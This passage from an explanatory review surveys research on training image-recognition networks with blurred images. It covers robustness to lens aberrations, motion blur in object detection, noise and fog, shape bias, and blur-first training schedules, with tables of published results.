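| Glass | 36.6% | 40.6% | 9% |

The network's accuracy improved most on the aberrations in its training set, then on round kernels of similar size, and least on glass blur, which also swaps pixels. Accuracy on motion blur rose by only 7 points, even though the astigmatism and coma kernels in training are directional. The order varies between networks. EfficientNet, a smaller network, gained 7 points on disk blur and 6 on motion blur.

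The gains also depended on the blur's strength. All five networks gained most on OpticsBench at the middle severity, the one used in training. Averaged over the four aberrations and disk blur, DenseNet161 gained 27 points at that severity but 14 at the highest.

The 2025 paper adds a more realistic test, LensCorruptions, based on the published designs of real photographic lenses. Müller and colleagues simulated light passing through 718 lenses and selected 100 that covered the whole range of quality. They computed blur kernels at five distances from the centre of the picture, because most lenses are blurrier towards the edges. Performance on these blurs varied significantly across the models they tested.

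The simulation converts each lens's blur into pixels by assuming that the finest stripes the sensor can record keep on average 20% of their amplitude. For a lens with roughly Gaussian blur, this gives a σ of about 0.6 pixels, well below the mildest disk blur in ImageNet-C, which is comparable to σ = 1.5. Blur from the lens alone is therefore usually much weaker than the blur in most experiments, although it can be considerably stronger with poor lenses and at the edges of a picture. The simulation leaves out depth, stray reflections, sensor noise and the camera's processing.

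### Motion blur in object detection

Lens aberrations mainly make it harder for a detector to classify objects. Müller and colleagues tested eight detectors on COCO images blurred with the OpticsBench kernels, and mean average precision fell from 46.8% to 25.7%. They then estimated how much correcting each type of error would raise the detectors' scores. On the blurred images, the gain from correcting wrong labels roughly doubled, from 2.7 to 5.3 points, while the gain from correcting badly placed boxes fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.6. They had left out the Zernike terms that shift the image, so objects stayed roughly where their boxes were.

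Motion blur creates a further problem because a smeared object has no single position. Of the two label corrections by Sayed and Brostow described earlier, centring the kernel makes the box mark the object's average position, while enlarging the box makes it cover the whole path. The choice matters most for small objects. If an object moves 40 pixels sideways, a box 80 pixels wide has to grow to 120 to cover the movement, and the original box fills two thirds of the enlarged one. A box 30 pixels wide has to grow to 70, and the original fills only 43% of it. A common scoring rule counts a detection as correct only if the overlap is at least 50%, so a detector that finds the small object's average position exactly would still fail against the enlarged box.

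To train detectors to handle motion blur, Sayed and Brostow simulated the path of a hand-held or moving camera. The camera's velocity changes randomly at each step, with occasional jerks, and the length of the path represents the exposure time. They used three degrees of shakiness and five exposure times, with 12,000 blur kernels for each combination. All training started from the same COCO-trained detector, and 90% of the training images were blurred.

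They then tested the detectors on three collections that pair sharp and blurry images of the same scenes. RealBlur contains photographs with real motion blur, taken with two cameras that share a shutter signal. The blurry images in GOPRO and REDS are only partly real, since they were made by blending successive frames of high-frame-rate video. The table gives mean average precision at 50% overlap, for sharp and then blurry images.

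| Detector | RealBlur | GOPRO | REDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4% / 29.0% | 35.9% / 19.6% | 42.0% / 24.4% |
| Blur-trained, kernels not centred | 40.5% / 34.5% | 33.1% / 25.7% | 36.8% / 28.8% |
| Blur-trained, kernels centred | 40.9% / 35.6% | 32.4% / 26.5% | 37.0% / 29.2% |
| Specialized networks | 42.9% / 35.3% | 34.8% / 27.1% | 40.1% / 31.5% |

Training a single network on centred kernels recovered about half of the score lost to blur on RealBlur, 43% on GOPRO and 28% on REDS. It also lowered the score on sharp images by 1.5 to 5 points, perhaps because so few of the training images were sharp. Centring the kernels raised the score by about a point or less on these three datasets, but by as much as 8 to 10 points on the most severe simulated blur, so misplaced boxes seem to matter most when the blur is extreme.

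The specialized system had three networks for long exposures, one for each degree of shakiness, and a fourth for sharp images and short exposures. A small additional network classified the blur and chose which of the four to use. The system removed most of the loss on sharp images and did better than the single network on two of the three blurry sets. Sayed and Brostow contrast this with image classification, where Vasiljevic and colleagues had gained only about a point and a half at radius 8 by training for that blur alone.

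The three collections came without labelled boxes, so Sayed and Brostow ran a more accurate detector on the sharp images and treated its boxes as correct. The scores therefore measure agreement with that detector, including its mistakes. They are still useful for comparing the tested detectors, because Sayed and Brostow used the same boxes for all of them and the gains appeared in all three collections.

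### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested classifiers on naturally blurry photographs. They collected 1,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for the class names plus "blurry". The blur in these pictures is affected by depth, movement and camera processing. They compared each model's error on these pictures with its average error on the four blurs of ImageNet-C. The table shows six of the ten models. DeepAugment, one of the training methods, alters photographs by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly distorted weights and signals.

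| Model | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 with both | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% |

Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, 41 ranked in the same order on both tests. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that performance on simulated blur is a good guide to performance on real blur. The agreement is much closer than that between disk blur and lens aberrations, partly because these ten models vary more in robustness than 50 good models do.

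The size of the gains carried over less well. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment reduced ResNet-50's error by 20 percentage points on simulated blur but by only 7 on the real photographs. Blur may not be the main cause of the errors on those photographs, because people who upload blurry pictures may also frame or light them unusually. Without sharp versions of the same pictures, we can't measure how much of the error is due to blur. With 1,000 pictures, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the small differences in the middle of the ranking are uncertain.

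Hendrycks and colleagues didn't include a model trained specifically on blurred images, so their results support using simulated blur to compare models but are only indirect evidence that training on it helps.

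## Does blur training help against noise, weather and other changes in images?

Training on blurred images usually also makes a model more accurate on noisy, pixelated and compressed images, though some experiments found almost no gain on noise. It helps little on images with fog, snow or low contrast, and models trained this way have not done noticeably better on new collections of ordinary photographs.

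### Results on 19 corruptions

The main evidence that blur training helps with more than blur comes from networks that Jang and Tong trained from scratch on sharp images, on their weak blur mixture (mostly sharp) and on their strong one (four-fifths blurred, up to σ = 8). They used eight architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, two VGG networks, three ResNets and CORnet-S, which reuses the same layers several times. Every network trained for 70 passes through a greyscale version of ImageNet's training set. None of the three training sets contained simulated noise or weather.

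Jang and Tong then tested the networks on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and its four extra ones, at all five severities. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19. At their threshold (p < 0.05), chance alone would produce about one significant result in 19 tests. The table shows where strong blur training helped.

| Type of corruption | Strong blur training helped | It did not help |
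|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian, defocus, glass, motion, zoom | |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle | |
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation, elastic distortion | Contrast |
| Weather and other | | Fog, frost, snow, brightness, spatter, saturation |

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light in a dim scene, impulse noise replaces random pixels with extreme values, and speckle noise is stronger in brighter areas. Elastic distortion stretches small regions of the image, and spatter adds drops of water or mud.

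The table lists 12 corruptions on which strong blur helped, so the total of 14 must include at least two of the other seven. Weak blur may explain the difference, because Jang and Tong report that it consistently raised accuracy on all types of corruption, though often by less than strong blur did. If so, weak blur may be the safer choice for a camera often used in bad weather. The result for saturation probably means little, because greyscale networks have no colour information to lose.

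Jang and Tong recommend blur as a standard augmentation for most applications, with "minimal downsides in performance", but the article's main text doesn't report accuracy on sharp images. This omission matters because only a fifth of the images in the strong mixture were sharp. Without that figure, readers can't work out how common corrupted images must be for strong blur training to improve overall accuracy.

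Blur training has brought wider gains across different network designs and ways of applying the blur. Three vision transformers trained with blur also tended to do better on ImageNet-C overall. So did an AlexNet trained on a mixture of sharp images and images that were sharp at the centre but increasingly blurred towards the edges, up to σ = 8. Jang and Tong compared CORnet-S, which repeats the same layers, with a shallow network and a deeper one that does not. After strong blur training, CORnet-S and the deeper network were the most robust, with a negligible difference between them, so the extra processing steps seem to matter more than whether the network repeats its layers.

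### Why noise and fog give different results

A change of spatial frequency explains much of this pattern. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, classify each corruption by the frequencies it alters. Let x be an image, C(x) its corrupted version and d = C(x) − x the difference between them. If H(d) is the part of d above some cutoff frequency, then the corruption's high-frequency share is

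‖H(d)‖² / ‖d‖²,

where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values of d.

Training on blurred images should also help a network cope with noise, if it teaches the network to use coarse structure. Blur mainly removes fine detail, and random noise also affects fine detail most. Noise adds equal energy at every frequency, and the fine detail in a natural image has little energy, so the noise swamps it but leaves the coarse structure largely readable. Filters for coarse patterns also average over many pixels, which cancels much of the noise.

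Fog adds a bright, smoothly varying veil, so most of its energy is at low frequencies. Reducing contrast to a fraction c mixes the image with a constant grey m:

C(x) = c·x + (1 − c)·m, so d = −(1 − c)·(x − m).

The difference is a fainter negative of the picture itself. Like the picture, it has most of its energy at low frequencies.

To test this account, Yin and colleagues added one striped wave of fixed strength at a time to CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinary network made many errors for all but the coarsest waves. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or with adversarial changes were much more robust to fine waves but slightly less robust to the coarsest. On noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

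They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a fixed filter in front of it. The low-pass filter kept frequencies up to about 22 cycles per image in each direction, close to the frequency at which a Gaussian blur of σ = 2 halves the amplitude. The high-pass filter removed only a small part of the spectrum, including the image's average brightness. The table gives top-1 accuracy, averaged over five severities for the corrupted images.

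| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Pixelation | 58.3% | 61.7% | 67.9% | 52.4% |
| JPEG compression | 66.3% | 70.0% | 56.9% | 63.9% |
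| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

The low-pass filter improved accuracy on noise, blur and pixelation but lowered it by 17 points on fog and 10 on contrast. Accuracy on sharp images fell by 5 points, too little to explain the losses on fog and contrast. The high-pass filter had the opposite effect on almost every corruption. Noise training gave the same kind of trade-off as the low-pass filter, although it left the images' fine detail in place.

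None of these networks was trained with blur augmentation, and the account only partly matches Jang and Tong's results. It predicts losses on fog and contrast, whereas Jang and Tong report that strong blur training did not improve accuracy on them. The mismatch is clearer for JPEG compression, where the low-pass filter lowered accuracy by 9 points and blur training raised it. This is probably because a filter removes fine detail from every image, while a network trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred images can still use fine detail when it is present.

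The frequency account also works less well for low frequencies than for high ones. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise" with the same average energy as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as they expected, but its accuracy on simulated fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest severity and by 5 points at the mildest. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, because coarse structure carries so much of the information in natural images. Contrast is also hard to explain by frequency, because lowering it weakens all frequencies by the same factor and so doesn't particularly affect the coarse patterns that a blur-trained network relies on.

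Models also differ in which image frequencies they are most sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure this sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which is how strongly the loss responds to each pixel. They find that it depends on the data set, training method and architecture, so the exact trade-off between corruptions may differ between networks.

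Training can improve accuracy on noise without lowering it on fog. Yin and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with AutoAugment, a varied set of image changes that another program had selected to improve accuracy on unaltered images. They removed the brightness and contrast changes, which would have overlapped with the test. Accuracy still rose to 58.0% on noise, 65.3% on fog and 56.6% on contrast, though it fell by about 3 points on zoom blur.

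### Conflicting results on noise

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Jang and Tong. They trained ResNet-50 networks on one distortion each and tested them on the others. Accuracy rose slightly in a few cases and fell in others. Two of the distortions were salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Every network that had not trained on a given kind of noise scored close to 6.25% on it, the accuracy expected from guessing among 16 classes. This was true of the network trained on blur, and even of the networks trained on the other kind of noise.

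Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on all their distortions except one kind of noise. The eight training distortions included blur, reduced contrast and the other kind of noise. Both networks did well on all eight but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

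Weak blur cannot explain why they found no transfer to noise, because their widest blur had σ = 40 pixels, five times as wide as Jang and Tong's. That may even be too strong to be useful. On a 224-pixel image, it halves the contrast of a pattern that repeats about once across the image, and it weakens finer detail even more. But they drew the width at random from a list that also included 1, 3 and 7 pixels, so the network was still trained on many blurred images with recognizable objects.

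Training from scratch does not explain the conflict either, because both groups did it. The architecture does not explain it, since Jang and Tong's eight networks included a ResNet-50. The difference between training from scratch and fine-tuning may help explain another negative result, the 2026 vision transformer study in which brief fine-tuning on blur did not help against noise.

The noise tests differed more. Geirhos and colleagues converted each image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30% before adding noise. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058. At 30% contrast, that is as strong relative to the image as a standard deviation of 0.19 at full contrast. The test therefore combined noise with low contrast, and Jang and Tong found that strong blur training does not help with low contrast.

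Results from Yin and colleagues support this explanation. Training a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on impulse noise, which is close to salt-and-pepper noise, from 42.1% to 67.9% on images without reduced contrast. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained on every corruption except the one being tested. Accuracy on impulse noise was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% after ordinary training. The training corruptions included two similar kinds of noise, so this test was easier than the one Geirhos and colleagues used. Still, training on one kind of noise clearly can improve accuracy on another, so the near-chance scores in the 2018 study are probably due in large part to its particular images.

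The two groups also measured different things. Geirhos and colleagues report accuracy at one intermediate strength of each distortion, so a modest gain could be missed if the noise was too strong for any network not trained on it. Jang and Tong looked for improvements across five strengths and eight architectures, which makes small gains much easier to detect, even if the networks remain poor at recognizing noisy images.

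Jang and Tong tested their networks on 17 tasks. Twelve match the manipulations in the 2018 experiments, including uniform noise, and the other five use sketches, stylized images, edge drawings, silhouettes and images with conflicting shape and texture. Blur training raised the combined accuracy on all 17 tasks, but one of them used blurred images, which were not new to the blur-trained networks. The combined figure also does not show how much of the gain came from uniform noise.

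A newer comparison from the same university laboratory supports the idea that blur training also helps against noise. Parde and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on 16 classes, using either sharp images or sets in which 50% or 75% of the images had blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, or simulated snow, fog and rain. For each network, they found the strongest blur and noise at which it could still classify images accurately. Blur training gave the broadest gains, improving robustness to both. Noise training improved robustness to noise greatly but robustness to blur only modestly. Weather training gave noticeably weaker gains than either.

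Parde and colleagues found that blur training helped against noise with 16 classes, the same number Geirhos and colleagues used, so the number of classes is unlikely to explain the conflict. Parde and colleagues attribute the weak effect of weather training to its mildness, since their networks trained on mild noise were only about as robust as those trained on weather. Training on more severe snow and fog would test this explanation further. Their results come from a May 2026 conference abstract that gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so they are better evidence that blur training helps against noise than of how much it helps.

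### Adversarial noise

Jang and Tong also tested adversarial robustness with a standard attack, projected gradient descent, which requires knowledge of the network's weights. It starts at a random point near the original image and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

The gradient ∇L shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss L. Each step of the attack moves every pixel by α = 0.001 in that direction. If the total change then exceeds a set limit, P brings it back within the limit. Jang and Tong ran 15 steps.

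When no pixel could change by more than 0.001, accuracy was 13.61% for the networks trained on sharp images and 19.63% for those trained on strong blur. When the square root of the summed squared pixel changes could not exceed 1, accuracy was 4.47% for the sharp-trained networks, 7.14% for the weak-blur networks and 12.04% for the strong-blur networks.

The gains were consistent across architectures but gave little protection. With changes of only 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one of the 256 steps in an image file, the attack still left the strong-blur networks wrong on four images in five. Work by Yin and colleagues suggests that removing a network's dependence on fine detail would not be enough, because an attacker can exploit whichever frequencies the network still uses. They found that attacks on an ordinary network contain a relatively large amount of high-frequency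 energy, but attacks on an adversarially trained network shift towards low frequencies.

### Shape and texture

If blur training makes networks rely on coarser patterns, it might also make them classify objects more by shape and less by texture. Researchers test this with images like the clock-textured bottle mentioned earlier. Shape bias is

number of shape answers / (number of shape answers + number of texture answers).

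For that image, "bottle" is a shape answer and "clock" is a texture answer. Any other answer is excluded from the shape bias calculation. A network that gives 600 shape answers and 400 texture answers therefore has the same shape bias, 60%, as one that gives 6 shape answers and 4 texture answers and gets every other image wrong.

On 1,280 such images in 16 categories, Jang and Tong's sharp-trained networks strongly favoured texture. Weak blur training shifted them slightly towards shape in every category. Strong blur training raised shape bias above 60%, much closer to the human level but still below it. Blur training also tended to raise shape bias in the three vision transformers.

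Yoshihara and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Mixed training slightly increased the shape bias of their 16-class AlexNet. Blur-only training increased it more, but also made the network much worse at recognizing objects in stylized images, where the original textures are replaced with those of paintings. Blur training had little effect on shape bias in the 1,000-class networks, but this result is hard to interpret because those networks rarely gave either the shape or the texture answer.

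Jang and Tong regard the small effect as typical of moderate blur and compare it with the result of their own weak mixture. But only 0.8% of the images in that mixture had a blur of σ = 4 or more, against 50% in the training set of Yoshihara and colleagues and 40% in the strong mixture. By that measure, Yoshihara and colleagues' training set was much closer to the strong mixture than to the weak one. It may matter more that a fifth of the strong mixture had σ = 8, which removes most texture, and that only a fifth of it was sharp, compared with half of Yoshihara and colleagues' set. The larger shift in the blur-only AlexNet suggests that the share of sharp images has an effect. Jang and Tong's networks also processed more than 70 million images during training, about 30 times as many as the 16-class AlexNet.

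A network can have a higher shape bias without using the overall arrangement of an object's parts. To test whether networks use this arrangement, Yoshihara and colleagues divided images into square tiles, from 4×4 to 32×32 per image. They either shuffled the tiles, which keeps local detail but destroys the layout, or covered alternate tiles with grey, which does the reverse. In an earlier study with the same kinds of image, people lost little accuracy when grey tiles covered part of the object, but an ordinary VGG-16 lost a great deal. Training AlexNet on a mix of sharp and blurred images did not improve its accuracy on the covered images. Varying the blur between σ = 0 and 4 made no difference, and neither did a first layer modelled on the visual cortex.

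These findings are compatible with the rise in shape bias. A network can give a shape answer because it recognizes one coarse part of the outline, such as a dog's head, without using how the head, legs and tail fit together. Jang and Tong did not run the tile test on their strong-blur networks, so those networks, which were exposed to more blur, might also make better use of layout.

Blur training brought the networks' answers closer to those of people. On the 17 tasks, Jang and Tong measured how often a network and a person were both right or both wrong about the same image. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so the researchers also measured agreement beyond what accuracy would predict. Strong-blur networks agreed best with people, followed by weak-blur networks and then sharp-trained ones. But the best training for agreement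 may depend on the test. Parde and colleagues compared the levels of blur and noise at which people and networks could first recognize each image. All the networks trained on degraded images matched the human levels better than the sharp-trained ones did, and those trained on noise matched best.

### New collections of photographs

All the changes so far came from software that edited existing images. A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test photographs that arises without such editing, for example because another team took the test photographs in other places or chose different objects. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on several test sets with such shifts. These included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure,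 and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes.

As with ImageNet-C, a higher score on a new test set may only reflect better general accuracy. Taori and colleagues allow for this by comparing each model with a trend line. They fit the line to 78 models trained without any special method for robustness. If a model scores a₁ on the original test and a₂ on the new one, its effective robustness is

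ρ = a₂ − β(a₁),

where β(a₁) is the score that the line predicts. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points instead of 5, and it may lie below the line. Taori and colleagues also calculate relative robustness, the change in a₂ when the same model receives the special training. A useful method should raise both.

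For ImageNetV2, the line fit the ordinary models almost perfectly, and most special training methods left models on or near it. Among the models outside the ordinary group, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Accuracy under Gaussian blur was among the better synthetic predictors of performance on new photographs, but models trained on Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on these collections. Something else, such as more varied training data, could improve both accuracy under blur and performance on new photographs without either causing the other.

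This result is consistent with the gains on real blurry photographs in the previous section. ImageNetV2 was collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, so blur is unlikely to be the main reason models make more errors on it. Blur training can remove errors due to missing fine detail, but it gives a model no new examples of unusual viewpoints, backgrounds or kinds of object. More training data gave the most consistent improvement, but the effect was small. At best, it cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

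Taori and colleagues also tested how well models coped with small changes between neighbouring video frames, scoring each model on the frame where it did worst. On one video collection, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points, because adversarial training had lowered their starting accuracy so much. A blur-trained model that loses a lot of accuracy on sharp images could also have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness.

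Drawings, paintings and sculptures may offer more room for improvement, because their textures differ from those of real objects. Two test sets consist of such images: ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains many kinds of artistic rendition. Models trained on extra data again did best on ImageNet-R, with effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, although the gains were uneven. A combination of DeepAugment and AugMix reached 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and also gained 5.7 points over the same model without that training. Like blur training, adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies, so blur-trained networks might also do better on artistic renditions. This evidence is indirect, because adversarial training changes much more than a network's use of fine detail.

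## Does it matter whether blurred images come early or throughout training?

A network that has to recognize blurred objects generally needs blurred images until the end of its training. Networks trained to recognize objects usually lose their robustness to blur if they start on blurred images and finish on sharp ones alone, although networks trained to recognize faces have kept it. Starting on blurred images can also make a network less accurate on sharp ones. Some papers published in 2025 report large gains from training schedules with an early period of blur, but one of these schedules also keeps a fifth of the images blurred to the end, and another changes contrast and colour as well as blur.

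### An idea from infancy

Newborns have a visual acuity below 20/600, which means they must be within 20 feet of an object to see the detail that an adult with normal sight sees from 600 feet. Their acuity improves over the first few years. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) proposed that this low early acuity may be useful. Without fine detail, a baby's visual system has to combine information over larger areas, which may help it recognize whole faces.

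Vogelsang and colleagues use the proposal to explain why children born with cataracts in both eyes can have trouble recognizing whole faces, even after late surgery gives them normal vision. They suggest that these children's first clear view of the world was too sharp. The standard explanation is that the brain needs to see faces during a critical period early in life.

They tested the idea by training AlexNet to recognize faces, using a blur of σ = 4. A network trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones recognized faces across a wide range of blur. A network trained only on sharp faces recognized only sharp ones, and one trained on sharp faces and then blurred ones recognized only blurred ones. Blur-to-sharp training also produced first-layer filters that covered larger areas of the image.

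Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment, with 250 passes through blurred faces followed by 250 through sharp ones, and got similar results. But they pointed out that the blur-to-sharp network was more accurate only when accuracy was averaged over all levels of blur. On sharp faces, the network that had never seen blur did better. The original study also didn't test mixed training. When Katzhendler and Weinshall trained a network on both a sharp and a blurred copy of every face throughout, for the same number of training steps, it beat the blur-to-sharp network at every level of blur.

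Katzhendler and Weinshall then tested whether training on blurred images first helps a network that later trains on the mixture. One network trained on blurred faces for 250 passes and then on the mixture for 500, while the other trained only on the mixture, for 500. The second was more accurate at every level of blur, although it had a third less training. They suggest that the blurred images moved the first network's weights to a poor starting point for the later training.

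Vogelsang and colleagues used blurred test images partly to represent faces seen from far away. Katzhendler and Weinshall represented distance more directly, by shrinking each face and surrounding it with empty space. On these shrunken faces, the sharp-only network beat the blur-to-sharp network at every size. Its features were also more useful for recognizing new people, indoor scenes and flowers, so the blur-to-sharp network's larger filters gave it no visible advantage. The difference on new people was smaller when the early blur was milder. These results are evidence against the idea that starting on blur is the best way to train a face network, but they confirm that a network trained this way can stay robust after a long final stage on sharp images.

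### Why object networks forget

In the 2021 study described earlier, Jang and Tong found that blur-to-sharp training gave lasting robustness for faces but not for objects. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, show when networks trained on objects lose their robustness. They trained MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet in five equal stages. The first four stages used filters that kept detail up to about 6, 18, 30 and 48 cycles per image, and the last used sharp images. The 6-cycle filter, the strongest, is roughly comparable to a Gaussian blur of σ = 6 or 7.

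Accuracy on the blurriest images fell to 0% as soon as the second stage began. The second-stage images were still heavily blurred, so a modest increase in detail was enough to undo what the network had learned. Accuracy on the second-stage images also fell when the third stage began, though less steeply.

Avberšek and colleagues trained another network through the same stages but kept some images from earlier stages at each new one. By the last stage, half of its images were sharp and an eighth came from each of the four filters. The table compares this network's top-1 accuracy with that of a network trained only on sharp images.

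| Finest detail in test images | Sharp images only | Blurred images kept to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No filter (sharp) | 60% | 51% |
| 48 cycles per image | 48% | 51% |
| 30 cycles per image | 36% | 50% |
| 18 cycles per image | 21% | 48% |
| 6 cycles per image | 0% | 32% |

Keeping the blurred images preserved the robustness but lowered accuracy on sharp images by nine points. Much of that loss may come from the schedule, since sharp images appeared only in the last stage and made up a tenth of all the images the network processed. A network trained on the final mixture from the start would probably have lost less, but Avberšek and colleagues did not train one.

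Yoshihara and colleagues got a similar result with a more gradual schedule. They lowered σ from 4 to 1 in steps of one every ten passes, then used only sharp images for the last 20 of 60 passes. Their 16-class AlexNet was barely more accurate on blurred images than the same network trained only on sharp images. They repeated the training with initial learning rates from 0.001 to 0.05 and with 60, 90 or 120 passes, and no combination did significantly better. The loss of robustness was greater in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a 1,000-class AlexNet.

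In the original schedule, the training steps shrank tenfold every 20 passes, so in the sharp-only stage they were a hundredth of their initial size. Either such small steps are enough to remove the robustness, or the network had already lost much of it while training on mildly blurred images. The MobileNet results make the second explanation plausible.

In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an ability when it continues training on data that no longer require it. In blur-to-sharp training, the share of blurred images falls from 100% to zero. In the last stage, the loss on blurred images no longer affects the weights, so it can rise uncorrected.

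A model can forget how to classify blurred images when it later trains on sharp ones, even though a sharp image still contains all the coarse structure of its blurred copy. In the made-up example of the cat classifier, blurred images can teach only the rule based on outlines. When training switches to sharp images, the classifier learns to give weight to fur texture so that it can exclude the stone statues. Eventually an outline is no longer enough on its own, and the classifier rejects blurred cats again.

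Faces are already easy to tell apart by their coarse structure, so there is probably less for training to correct. For objects, Yoshihara and colleagues suggest two possible remedies. One is to protect the weights that matter most for blurred images from later changes. The other is to keep showing the network some of the earlier images, which makes the last stage a form of mixed training.

### Can early blur do lasting harm?

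Forgetting affects accuracy on blurred images, but early blur may also have a lasting effect on accuracy on sharp ones. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto compare this effect with critical periods in animals. For example, a kitten that has one eye sewn shut during a certain period after birth does not develop normal vision in that eye. They trained a network on blurred images up to a chosen point, switched to sharp images, and measured its final accuracy.

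Networks that had seen blurred images for too long never fully caught up. They were most sensitive to blur after about 30 passes through the training data, during the early phase of rapid learning, and blur introduced much later had little or no effect. Turning the early images upside down or scrambling their labels caused no lasting harm. According to Achille and colleagues, these changes differ from blur because they affect only high-level features or the last layer. The harm from blur also grew with the number of convolutional layers, which suggests that later layers have trouble adapting once they have built on poor early features.

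*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a related effect in a network with two input pathways. The two inputs were equally informative, but one was blurred at the start of training. Even after long training with both inputs sharp, the network did not learn to combine them as well as a network trained without blur. The deficit was again larger in deeper networks.

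However, early blur doesn't always lower accuracy on sharp images. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a large set of images in more than 500 everyday categories. They reduced the blur from σ = 5 to none over the first 50 passes through the training data and ran each version ten times. On greyscale images, the networks that started on blurred images were more accurate than those trained only on sharp ones. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on sharp ImageNet images, even for narrow categories such as particular breeds.

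Early blur brought little benefit on colour images. Jinsi and colleagues suggest that colour gives a network another way to recognize objects, so it gains less from learning to rely on shape. The benefit on greyscale images was also smaller when they used a learning-rate schedule, which adjusts the size of the training steps during training. Most modern training uses colour images and such a schedule, so the benefit may be small in practice.

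### A schedule that keeps some blur

Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, argue that early blur is worth a small loss of accuracy on sharp images. Their method, the Visual Acuity Curriculum, uses blurred images for the first fifth of training. On CIFAR-10 it makes 13 passes through the data at a blur of σ = 2, then 27 at σ = 1, then 160 in which most images are sharp. On ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes, it makes 1, 3, 5 and 11 passes at σ = 8, 4, 2 and 1, then 80 in which most images are sharp.

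The final stage includes blurred images because Raj and Gandhi noticed that their network became much worse on blurred images after it moved to sharp ones. To prevent this, they added a replay rule. For each image in stage k, the program draws a blur level from all the stages so far, with probability

pⱼ = nⱼ / (n₁ + … + nₖ),

where nⱼ is the number of passes assigned to stage j. In the last stage on CIFAR-10, this gives 13/200 = 6.5% of images with σ = 2, 27/200 = 13.5% with σ = 1 and 80% with no blur. The method is therefore a period of blur-only training followed by mixed training, with a fifth of the images blurred to the end.

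The table shows results for five of the seven combinations of network and data set that Raj and Gandhi tested. Each cell gives the error after ordinary training, followed by the error with the curriculum. They call their score on corrupted images mCE, but it is a plain average of the error rates, without the usual scaling by AlexNet's errors. The last column uses the break-even formula from earlier to show how common corrupted images must be for the curriculum to reduce total errors.

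| Network and data | Error on sharp images | Error on corrupted images | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.24% / 6.92% | 25.03% / 18.78% | 21% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 6.55% / 10.37% | 28.67% / 20.37% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 7.07% / 7.66% | 17.00% / 16.39% | 49% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 13.12% / 15.24% | 53.66% / 49.23% | 32% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 10.96% / 15.98% | 51.86% / 49.03% | 64% |

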